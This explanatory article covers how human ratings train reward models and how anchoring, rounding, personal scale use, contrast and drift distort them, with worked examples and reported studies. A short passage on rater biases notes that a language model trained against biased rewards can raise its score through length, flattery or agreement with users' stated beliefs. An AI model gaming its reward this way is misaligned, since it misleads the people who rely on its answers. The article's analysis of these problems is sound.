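# Noise and bias in the human ratings that train reward models

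## How human ratings train a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Language model developers need this estimate because many of the qualities they want, such as clarity or tact, can't be calculated with a formula or checked against an answer key. They pay people, known as raters or annotators, to judge a limited set of responses, fit the reward model to those judgements, and then use it to score responses that no person has read. Raters make errors. They round their scores, drift towards a number they have just seen, use the same scale in different ways, and contradict themselves when they rate the same item twice. Some of these errors cancel out, but others end up in the reward model.

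The main use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the reward model replaces the environment that would supply the reward in a video game, for example, and developers have to learn it from people. Reward models also filter training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) mentions keeping the highest-scoring of ten responses to a prompt, or dropping every response below a cut-off. In both uses the language model trains on responses that scored well, so flaws in the scores can carry over into its behaviour.

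Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. This layer turns the model's internal representation at the end of the response into a number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It also trained a newer type, the generative reward model, which writes a critique of the response before scoring it.

### What raters supply

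Raters can score one response on its own (an absolute score), choose between two responses to the same prompt, or say how much better the preferred response is (a preference strength). In a toy example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a rater gives a sentence about Paris 4 out of 5, and separately prefers a fuller answer about Paris to the single word "Paris". If the rater had called the fuller answer "slightly better" or "much better", that would have been a preference strength.

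Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls the choice between scoring responses and comparing them the biggest decision in collecting preference data. Common practice is to compare them. Some scales for recording how strongly a rater prefers one response have five points with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used eight points and no tie, which forces the rater to favor one response. Even graded comparisons are commonly reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

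Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected all of these judgements on the same responses. Their raters saw a prompt with two responses and scored each one on a five-point scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. The raters then picked one of six options, running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage raters from staying neutral. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

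The formats agreed closely. The difference between two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point scale. That is plausible, but some of the consistency may come from their instructions, which asked raters to favour the shorter answer when two responses tied on everything else.

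### Two rules for training

Regression is the simpler rule. For a response y to a prompt x, with a human score s and a reward model output r(x, y), the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If a rater gives a response 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the squared-error loss is 0.8² = 0.64, and training moves the prediction up towards 4. If three raters give the response 3, 4 and 5, a prediction of 4 has a total loss of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while a prediction of 4.5 has a total of 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.75. The mean of the scores always gives the smallest total, so a regression reward model is trained towards the average rating. Rating errors change that target only if they shift the average.

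Choices need a different rule, since a choice contains no number to predict. The usual one comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as p = e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

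P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap, r_A − r_B. With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the chance for A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training therefore widens the gap a little after a choice that agrees with the model's ranking and narrows it much more after a choice that contradicts it. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, these changes balance at a gap of about 1.

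Under this rule, the size of the gap depends on how often raters disagree. If all 100 raters chose A, widening the gap would always lower the loss, whether they found A slightly better or much better. Many datasets have only one label for each pair, so the reward model has to infer the size of each gap from patterns across similar pairs. Some variants of the loss also use how strongly raters preferred one response over the other.

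The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. A reward of 4 on one prompt therefore need not mean a better response than a reward of 2 on another, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out, whereas scores from a regression model can be compared across prompts. The best Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained gave rewards between −33.50 and 2.654 on a standard test set. Their regression models mostly stayed within the 0-to-4 range of their training data, where 4 meant perfectly helpful and 0 not helpful. A fixed quality cut-off makes sense for regression scores but not for Bradley–Terry rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a reward model trained on comparisons as a proxy, to be tested on held-out pairs and on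 the behaviour it leads to. Bradley–Terry is also an approximation to how people choose, and much of the argument about rating formats concerns where it fails.

### Noise and bias

Both rules take the human judgement as their target, so it matters what kind of error the judgement contains. Random noise has no consistent direction: one rater is a little generous on this item, another a little harsh. Systematic bias has a direction that persists from one rating to the next. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, records the psychologist's short definitions: bias is the average of the errors, and noise is their variability. The two add up in a simple way:

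mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Take five raters who score one response from 0 to 100, and suppose that its true quality is 60.

| Rater | Score | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | +2 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | +10 | 100 |
| 3 | 66 | +6 | 36 |
| 4 | 74 | +14 | 196 |
| 5 | 68 | +8 | 64 |
| Mean | 68 | +8 | 80 |

The five scores have a mean squared error of 80, which is the sum of the squared bias and the variance. The bias is the average error, 8, and its square is 64. The scores deviate from their own mean of 68 by −6, 2, −2, 6 and 0, which gives a variance of 16. Replacing the five scores with their average removes the error due to noise but leaves the error due to bias, so the squared error falls from 80 to 64.

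Averaging ratings from more raters reduces variance but not bias. If single ratings have a bias of 8 and a variance of 16, the average of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of 64 + 16/n. That is 67.2 with five raters and 64.3 with fifty, so adding more ratings soon helps very little. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. An error that all the raters share does not cancel in the average, so it acts as a bias.

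The example assumes a true score, which nobody has for the quality of a real response. Noise can be measured without one. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which interchangeable staff all judge the same case and the auditor measures only how much their judgments differ, so nobody needs to know the right answer. At one insurance company, executives expected the premiums their underwriters set to differ by about 10%, but the figure was closer to 55%.

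Bias is harder to identify. Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The raters may have favoured whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also received the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% against 33.9%), but raters had both responses in view when they gave those scores, so the order may have affected them too. Showing the same pairs in reverse order would test the first explanation, whereas collecting more ratings in the same order would only measure the difference more precisely.

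Disagreement between raters is not always error. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability, and he remarks that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. If one rater likes terse answers and another likes detail, neither has made a mistake, but a reward model with a single output will blend their preferences.

### Reliability

Reliability measures how consistent repeated judgements are. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different raters on the same item, and intra-rater reliability is one rater's agreement with their own earlier judgement of it. Low inter-rater agreement can reflect carelessness or real differences of opinion. Low intra-rater agreement is harder to attribute to differences of opinion, though people do change their minds.

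Raw percentages of agreement overstate how reliable raters are, because people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and can be negative when raters disagree more than chance predicts. In his smallest example, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, chance alone would make them disagree on about 44% of items, and they actually disagree on 40%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.44, or 0.095 with unrounded figures, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

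Alpha also depends on how disagreements are weighted. For a second dataset, with four observers and values from 1 to 5, Krippendorff gets 0.74 when all disagreements count equally and 0.85 when small ones count less than large ones. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat anything below about 0.67 as unusable, but a value means little unless readers know which weighting was used.

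Filtering also changes measured agreement. Wang and colleagues used a related statistic, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights large disagreements more heavily, and found agreement of 0.489 on their raw preference labels. Agreement rose to 0.843 after they kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the pairs on which even those three differed widely. It rose to 0.878 after they also dropped the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Discarding labels that disagree will raise agreement among almost any raters, so 0.878 describes the cleaned dataset, and 0.489 is the better guide to how well people agree on this task.

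No reliability figure can rule out a bias that all the raters share. If all five raters scored every response exactly eight points too high, alpha would still be 1.

### Errors of scale and errors of taste

Suppose two people read the same pair of responses and both find the second slightly better, but one scores them 70 and 75 and the other 40 and 80. Their scores differ even though their judgements match, because error arose when they converted those judgements into numbers. Rounding, anchoring and personal differences in using the scale also introduce error at this step. A different question or scale could in principle reduce this error.

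Another problem is that some raters simply prefer long or flattering answers. This preference is part of their judgement, so it will affect scores, choices and preference strengths alike, and changing the rating format can do little about it. Lambert lists several such biases in preference data, including preferences for verbosity, for agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and for a good opening. *HelpSteer2* notes that longer responses are more helpful on average. A reward model trained on plain choices may come to reward length for its own sake, since it can detect length in the text and averaging over raters who share the preference does not remove it. A language model trained against those rewards can then raise its score by writing more.

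### The disagreement over what to ask

Raters make mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether to ask them for scores or comparisons. *HelpSteer2* favors scores, arguing that they give the reward model more information about what makes a good response than a binary preference does. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the usual argument for comparisons, which is that people often find them easier and make them more reliably.

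Wang and colleagues compared the rating formats using matched data. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0, plain Bradley–Terry 91.5, and a Bradley–Terry variant that uses preference strength 92.7. They concluded that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information raters give. However, their raters scored both responses just before comparing them, so the scores may have influenced the comparisons, and the experiment cannot show what either question would have produced alone. The results give some support to absolute scores, plain choices and graded preferences. Some sceptics argue that many ratings record no stable preference, in which case asking a better question would not be enough.

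## How human ratings go wrong

Psychologists and survey researchers have spent decades studying the errors people make when they turn an opinion into a number. Most of their evidence comes from asking people about prices, dots on a screen or their own health, and much less comes from people rating text written by language models.

### Anchoring

In the standard anchoring experiment, people compare a quantity with an arbitrary number and then estimate the quantity. Those given a high number make higher estimates. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after correcting for publication bias. If scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 15, an effect this large would shift them by about 12 points. The effect was weaker or absent when people only happened to see the number, when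 it was drawn at random, or when they had an incentive to be accurate. So a number that raters only happen to see on the screen should bias their scores less than one they have to compare with the response, such as the score of an example answer.

Researchers disagree about why anchoring happens. The oldest explanation is that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Other explanations are that the anchor brings similar numbers to mind, that people look for reasons why it might be correct, or that the anchor briefly distorts their sense of the scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) tested the last explanation. Participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale, so each comparison should have overwritten any distortion left by the one before. When they later estimated the objects, each estimate still moved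 towards that object's own anchor.

*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people may stop adjusting from an anchor too soon because an adjustment feels extreme when it uses all the available room. In one experiment, people were less likely to move at least 6 units from the anchor when 6 was the maximum than when they could move up to 15. A rater who starts from an example near the top of a scale may similarly hesitate to go all the way to the bottom.

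In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) looked for anchoring in ratings of chatbots. They trained three chatbots on Reddit conversations and recruited 77 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker rated 50 sets of replies for readability (whether the reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fit the conversation), using any numbers they liked. Some workers also saw an anchor, which was the reply a person had written in the same conversation, with a score of 100 beside it. The researchers divided the workers into four groups by whether they saw the anchor and whether the two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens.

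| Questions | Anchor | Workers | Mean rating | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | No | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| One screen | Yes | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| Separate screens | No | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| Separate screens | Yes | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

Workers who saw the anchor gave ratings about 14 points higher when both questions were on one screen and about 8 points higher when the questions were on separate screens. In the one-screen groups, the difference was larger for readability (83.13 against 64.97) than for coherence (62.74 against 52.89).

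Most of the effect came from slow workers. In the one-screen groups, people who took less than the average time of 57 minutes gave a mean rating of 71.19 without the anchor and 73.53 with it. Among slower workers, the means were 39.65 and 72.35. On separate screens, quick workers' mean ratings with and without the anchor also differed by only about 2 points. The paper's tables give different sizes for the one-screen subgroups. Only one version matches the overall means, and it includes only seven slow workers who rated without the anchor. The direction of the result fits the wider literature, but the size of the effect depends on very few people.

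The free scale makes the result harder to interpret. Without an example, each worker has to choose their own units, so a 59 from one person and a 73 from another may express the same opinion. The example gave everyone the same meaning for 100, so some of the rise in the ratings may come from this change of units rather than from a change in what the workers thought of the replies. The example also combined a number with a text, and Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of the two caused the effect. Showing some workers the same text with a score of 50, and others the text with no score, would separate the effect of the number from that of the text.

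The finding on agreement matters more for reward models. Santhanam and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Agreement was higher with the anchor in three of the four comparisons. When the questions were on separate screens, agreement on coherence was 0.151 without the anchor and 0.727 with it. Earlier researchers had found that raters agree more when they compare each response with a scored example, and took this as a reason to use one. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the extra agreement.

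For agreement to rise, the scored example must have made the raters more alike relative to the differences between replies. A uniform pull towards 100 would not do this. If every score moved a quarter of the way to 100, a 40 would become 55 and an 80 would become 85. The gap would shrink from 40 to 30 whether it was between two raters or two replies, so the share of variation due to the replies would stay the same. The example may have given the raters a common unit, which would be an improvement. Or the raters may all have scored how closely each reply resembled the human one, which would make them consistent without making them right. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so higher agreement after adding a scored example is weak evidence that the ratings got better.

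In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2021) ran 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults to test when anchors have the most influence. Participants estimated things such as the number of dots in a display, or the most they would pay for hotels and donuts. People's guesses spread out more as quantities get larger, since 200 dots leave more room for plausible guesses than 20 do. As Lee and Morewedge had predicted, anchoring also grew with the size of the quantity. Tests with irrelevant anchors showed that uncertainty amplified an existing bias and could not produce the effect alone.

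The amplification could affect ratings of text. Suppose a rater is sure that a short answer deserves between 57 and 63, but can only place a long technical answer between 45 and 75. A high anchor might push the first score to 63 and the second to 75, even if both answers deserve 60. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour whatever makes a response hard to judge. This is an extrapolation, since Lee and Morewedge varied the size of prices and counts, not the difficulty of a text.

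An anchor can bias ratings even if it isn't a number. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, had 246 people rate the quality of imaginary products with an unnumbered slider. A marked interval on the slider showed where the true quality lay, and every point in the interval was equally likely. Participants earned more the closer they came to the true quality, so the best answer was the middle of the interval. Those who saw a suggested rating at the very top of the slider rated too high. A suggestion at the very bottom made no difference compared with no suggestion. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf cite earlier work on performance ratings that also found low anchors weaker than high ones. On this evidence, a slider that starts at the top is more likely to bias ratings than one that starts at the bottom.

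It is uncertain how far anchoring effects carry over to opinions about quality. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka describe anchoring as robust in classic estimation tasks but inconsistent across studies of preferences. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people say they would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. Rating a response involves both factual judgments, such as whether it contains errors, and preferences, such as how pleasant it is to read.

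In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that measures of individual susceptibility are unreliable. Hiding the anchoring number from raters is therefore a more promising remedy than trying to identify the most susceptible raters and correct their scores.

### Round numbers

People rating on a 0-to-100 scale use far fewer than the 101 available values, tending to choose round numbers. No published study appears to isolate this tendency in human ratings of model responses, so the best evidence comes from surveys on other subjects.

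Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of various future events. These are the 56,497 answers, collected between 2002 and 2014, on the chance of living to 75 or beyond:

| Answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9% |
| 0 or 100 | 20.4% |
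| 25 or 75 | 8.2% |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 27.0% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 12.0% |
| Any other multiple of 5 | 5.2% |
| Any other number | 1.4% |
| No answer | 3.8% |

About half of the respondents rounded more coarsely in the middle of the scale than near its ends, while only about 5% did the reverse. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less.

Why people round is less clear. Manski and Molinari suggested in earlier work that some people round to keep communication simple, and others to convey that they only partly know the answer. Other researchers think that some respondents say 50 when they mean "I have no idea". The setting also affects rounding. *Video in Survey Interviews*, which treats rounding as a sign of less thoughtful answering, found that more people rounded at least once in a live video interview than in a web survey.

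*The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life* (Shmueli, 2005) is closer to the task of rating responses, because its participants judged quality. About 4,500 Israelis scored their own health on a numbered scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). Of their scores, 89% ended in 0 and 9% in 5. Of the scores from 41 to 50, 98% were exactly 50. Of those from 91 to 100, only 76% were exactly 100, and more than 9% were not multiples of 5.

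Shmueli argues that rounding can't explain this, because it would produce the same share of round numbers everywhere on the scale. He proposes that people judge their health as better or worse than a reference point at 50, which is the midpoint and the traditional pass mark in Israeli schools. But he assumes that people round equally coarsely across the whole scale. Giustinelli and colleagues later found that many people don't, and rounding to tens or fifties in the middle and to fives or ones near the top would produce much the same pattern. Under either explanation, 50 gets more answers than it would if people simply rounded to the nearest ten.

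Ordinary rounding does less damage than one might expect, though it can hide or exaggerate differences between responses. If a rater rounds every score to the nearest 10, responses worth 76 and 84 both get 80, so a difference of 8 disappears. Responses worth 73 and 77 get 70 and 80, so a difference of 4 becomes 10.

Now take many pairs with a true difference of 4, scattered evenly over the scale. The two scores end up different only if a rounding boundary (65, 75, 85 and so on) lies between them. The boundaries are 10 points apart, so this happens in 4 pairs out of 10. The other 60% become ties. The average recorded difference is

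0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

which is correct. The same holds for any true difference d below 10: the rater records 10 with probability d/10 and 0 otherwise, for an average of d. The cost is random noise with a variance of d(10 − d). For a difference of 4 that is 24, or a standard deviation of about 4.9, which is larger than the difference itself. Rounding never reverses the order of two responses, though. It can only turn a preference into a tie.

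This result depends on the pairs being scattered. If five raters all privately think a response is worth 57 and round to the nearest 10, they will all write 60, and collecting more ratings won't remove the error of 3. Some disagreement between raters helps, because their private opinions fall on both sides of a rounding boundary and the rounding errors partly cancel.

A developer who discards ties no longer gets the correct average. When the true difference is 4, every remaining pair shows a difference of 10, 2.5 times the true value. When the true difference is 1, only 10% of pairs remain, but they also show a difference of 10. Discarding ties therefore removes most of the evidence that two responses are nearly equal and exaggerates the small differences that remain.

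Favouring one number beyond ordinary rounding biases the average score, even if nobody discards any ratings. Suppose a group of responses has true scores spread evenly between 50 and 60, with a mean of 55. Rounding to the nearest ten moves half of them to 50 and half to 60, so the mean stays at 55. If raters instead give them all 50, the mean falls to 50. If raters also give 50 to responses between 40 and 50, that group's mean rises from 45 to 50, and the ratings no longer show any difference between the two groups. Favouring 100 can only raise scores, because no response can score above it. If raters give 100 to everything over 90, a group with a true mean of 95 averages 100, and very good responses become indistinguishable from perfect ones.

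Rounding also affects how many measurements fall past a cut-off. *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy* describes 50 simulated surveys of child malnutrition in which the researchers rounded the children's weights to increasingly coarse steps, from 0.1 kg to 1 kg. The share of children counted as malnourished rose from 8.03% to 9.87% because rounding widened the spread of the measurements and pushed more of them past the cut-off. Developers who drop all responses rated below a threshold could discard too many for the same reason.

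Giustinelli and colleagues account for rounding by treating each answer as a range. They infer how coarsely a person rounds from all of that person's answers, an average of about 107 per respondent. If someone rounds to the nearest 10, an answer of 70 could mean anything from 65 to 75. A 50 is much less informative from a person who only ever answers 0, 50 or 100 than from someone who also uses 45 and 55. Raters who score hundreds of responses would provide enough answers to use the same method.

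### Personal scale use

A common way to describe how a rater's opinions become scores is

score = a + b × opinion

where a moves all of a rater's scores up or down, and b stretches or compresses them. Suppose that four raters privately agree that three responses deserve 40, 60 and 80.

| Rater | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Difference, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports opinions exactly | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
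| Severe (15 points lower) | 25 | 45 | 65 | 40 |
| Narrow range (half as far from 60) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Extreme (twice as far from 60) | 20 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

All four raters rank the responses correctly, but the ranking can go wrong when different people score different responses. If the severe rater scores the middle response and the narrow-range rater scores the worst one, the worst response gets 50 and the middle one gets 45. Severity doesn't affect comparisons within one rater's scores, because it leaves the differences between them unchanged. A narrow or extreme range changes the size of those differences, even when one person scores every response. Standardisation is meant to remove the effects of both severity and range.

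Whether these habits act as noise or as bias depends on how developers assign responses to raters. If they assign them at random, each response has the same chance of getting a harsh rater, and averaging over more raters helps. But if the harshest raters are specialists who see only the mathematics questions, mathematics answers will score too low however many specialists rate them.

The Health and Retirement Study suggests that such habits last. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven groups, from those who answered nothing, through those who used only 0 and 100, to those who gave unrounded numbers in the middle of the scale. From one survey to the next, two years later, 41% to 44% stayed in the same group and about 80% stayed in the same or a neighbouring one. Only 2% to 3% of people answered 0 or 100 to every question in a survey, and a similar share used only 0, 50 and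 100. Some of those people may simply have been certain about everything they were asked.

Raters can also be generous as a group, simply because a task is presented as a rating. In Oezcelik and Tolksdorf's experiment, one group rated quality on a slider with no suggested rating, and another did the same slider task without any mention of quality or ratings. Both groups earned the most by choosing the middle of the interval, but the group rating quality chose higher values.

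Online product ratings are both lenient and extreme, with many high scores, some low ones and few in between. One reason is that people tend to post a rating when they are delighted or annoyed. Raters of model responses have to score whatever they receive, but their scores can also cluster at the ends of the scale.

In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. In a pilot, annotators scored each question from 1 to 5 on three qualities: the effort needed to answer it, the evidence behind it, and its grounding in the paper's content. A quarter of the way through the annotations, over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5. The researchers then replaced the scale with a score of 0 or 1 for each quality.

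Part of this split was probably real. Human reviewers had written some of the questions and language models had written the rest. On the later 0-or-1 scoring, human questions averaged 1.57 out of 3, while those from the model Qwen2.5-32B averaged 0.05. If a model fails almost every time, giving it mostly 1s is accurate. Grounding is also nearly yes-or-no, since a question either engages with the paper's details or could apply to any paper.

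Effort is harder to see as all-or-nothing, because a question can require a little thought or a lot. Two stronger models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also averaged 0.80 and 0.60, between the extremes. But a mix of clear successes and clear failures could produce those averages as easily as a set of middling questions. The annotators were the paper's authors, so they may also have shared a habit of deciding "good" or "bad" first and choosing the number afterwards. They could test this by comparing pairs of questions that both received a 5. If they consistently preferred one question in a pair, the ratings had missed a real difference, and 0-or-1 scoring would miss it too.

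### Contrast and drift

People's judgements tend to shift towards a number they have seen, but can shift away from an example. A decent answer looks worse straight after an excellent one. Psychologists call this contrast and have found it in judgements of physical sensations and of other people. The two effects can occur together. When people estimate the number of dots in a series of displays, their estimates shift away from the number in the previous display but towards their own previous answer.

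Contrast with the previous response and the pull of its score can therefore cancel out. Suppose a response worth 60 follows one that was worth 90 and scored 90. If contrast lowers the new score by a tenth of the 30-point difference, and the previous score raises it by the same amount, the rater still gives 60. A developer who looked only at the final scores would find no effect of order. But if the rater had given the previous response only 70, contrast would still subtract 3 points, while the previous score would add only 1, a tenth of the 10-point difference between 70 and 60. The new response would then get 58.

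Santhanam and colleagues' experiment roughly compares the two effects. Ratings of a weak chatbot went up when an articulate human reply was shown beside its output, although the contrast should have made the chatbot look worse. Either the number 100 or the change of units outweighed the contrast.

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf directly tested whether earlier ratings influence later ones. In one version of their task, participants worked in groups of five and saw the group's average rating from the previous round as a suggested rating for the current round. Each round had its own independent interval, so the old average contained no information about the new quality. People still rated too high when they saw it, mainly when the earlier average was high. They also trusted this suggestion more than one fixed at the top or bottom of the slider.

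Random ordering turns most of these effects into noise, since each response then follows good ones for some raters and bad ones for others. A fixed order leaves them as bias. If a weak model's answer always comes just before a strong model's, for example, contrast will raise the strong model's score every time. When raters see both answers on the same screen, contrast may widen the difference between the two scores.

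Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standards over a session. Raters get tired, or they learn what a typical response looks like and stop being impressed by it. A rater who becomes a tenth of a point harsher with each response will score the fiftieth about 5 points lower than they would have at the start. This adds noise if the responses are shuffled, but if they are grouped by topic, the last topic gets the harshest scores. Sharma and colleagues give fatigue as one reason for not asking people to score all 15,500 of their questions. Santhanam and colleagues' workers rated 50 sets of replies in about an hour, which is long enough for standards to change, but the reported means average over the whole task and would not show drift.

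## The case for absolute scores

Supporters of absolute scores accept that raters anchor, round and use scales differently. They argue that a score still contains information that a choice between responses leaves out, and that developers can correct many of its errors afterwards.

Scores show both which of two responses a rater prefers and by how much, while a plain choice shows only the preference. A rater who scores two responses 90 and 40 would make the same choice as one who scores them 90 and 85. Scores also show whether both responses were good or both were bad. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) lists this absolute position on a quality scale as one of two advantages of scores. The other is that researchers can adjust each rater's scores for personal habits.

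Turning scores into rankings has drawbacks. Equal scores become ties, even though Nvidia's raters often had a consistent preference between responses they had scored equally. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, also warn that people who spend very little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own rankings.

### Weighing one prompt against another

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for recording how strongly raters prefer a response. Training a language model usually improves some responses at the expense of others, so a developer needs to know which improvements matter most. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices between responses to the same prompt can't provide that information.

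Their proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a safe dose of a painkiller, and model A gets it right while model B gives a dangerous answer. The other asks for a birthday poem, and B's poem is better. Two developers agree on both points but weigh them differently:

| Developer | Value of A's better dose | Value of B's better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
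| Runs a health service | 100 | 1 | A |
| Runs a greeting-card app | 2 | 5 | B |

If each developer compares the responses prompt by prompt, both record that A wins on the dose and B wins on the poem. A training method that receives only these comparisons must select the same model for both developers, so one gets the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on every one.

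Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model can't use how often raters disagree to measure how much better one response is than another. Almost everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and almost everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model gives both pairs a similar difference in reward.

The proof covers only comparisons within a prompt. A developer could instead ask a rater which improvement matters more, the safer dose or the better poem, and that one answer would be enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest that future researchers could infer how strong a preference is from choices between lotteries.

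Ordinary scores can have the same problem. If raters judge each response against the best possible answer to its own prompt, the dangerous dose and the weak poem might both get 2 out of 5, and the better response to each prompt might get 5. The two improvements would then look equally important. Whitfill and Slocum reject simple rating scales on similar grounds, since a 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1.

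### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum wanted a scale on which 5 units are worth five times as much as 1 on any prompt, so they used money. Their labellers picked the better of two responses and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. This measures strength of preference on an open-ended scale, because labellers price the difference between two responses and never score either one alone. The experiments therefore test whether it is useful to record strength of preference, which is only part of the case for absolute scores.

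Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made over 25,000 judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and from an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount added roughly 6% to 10% to the time each item took. One labeller named 6.34 for replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a real answer about data structures. In another judgement, the amount for a more formal explanation of the phrase "nuclear family" was only 0.13.

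Labellers only stated amounts and didn't pay them, so Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier findings that stated and real payments are broadly similar. They divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation so that those who named large sums wouldn't dominate. On a small separate set, agreement between labellers was about 67%. If that is how often two labellers picked the same response, guessing would have given 50%.

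The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. Standard DPO uses only the choices. Whitfill and Slocum's version also has a reward gap for each pair, which it fits to the labeller's stated amount w:

loss = (reward gap − w)²

In the first experiment, two models differed on three prompts, so labellers could judge the models as a whole. For each prompt, they chose between the responses and priced them, and then they said which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on prices favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and training on choices did so 83.3% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, prices led to an acceptable model 44 times and choices 16 times, with ties counting as a success for both.

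Choices were therefore enough in most cases, but amounts helped a great deal when the methods disagreed. The test somewhat favoured amounts, because labellers had already priced every prompt and could add up their own figures. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Training on the exact differences between its rewards produced a 50% higher average reward than training only on its choices. This is a good estimate of how much preference intensity could add if raters made no errors, but it doesn't show whether people report intensity accurately enough for it to be useful.

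In the third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on the human data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the test pairs by whether the better response was stronger mainly in substance or in style. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts used to compare a model's responses with GPT-4's.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
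| Preferred response, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

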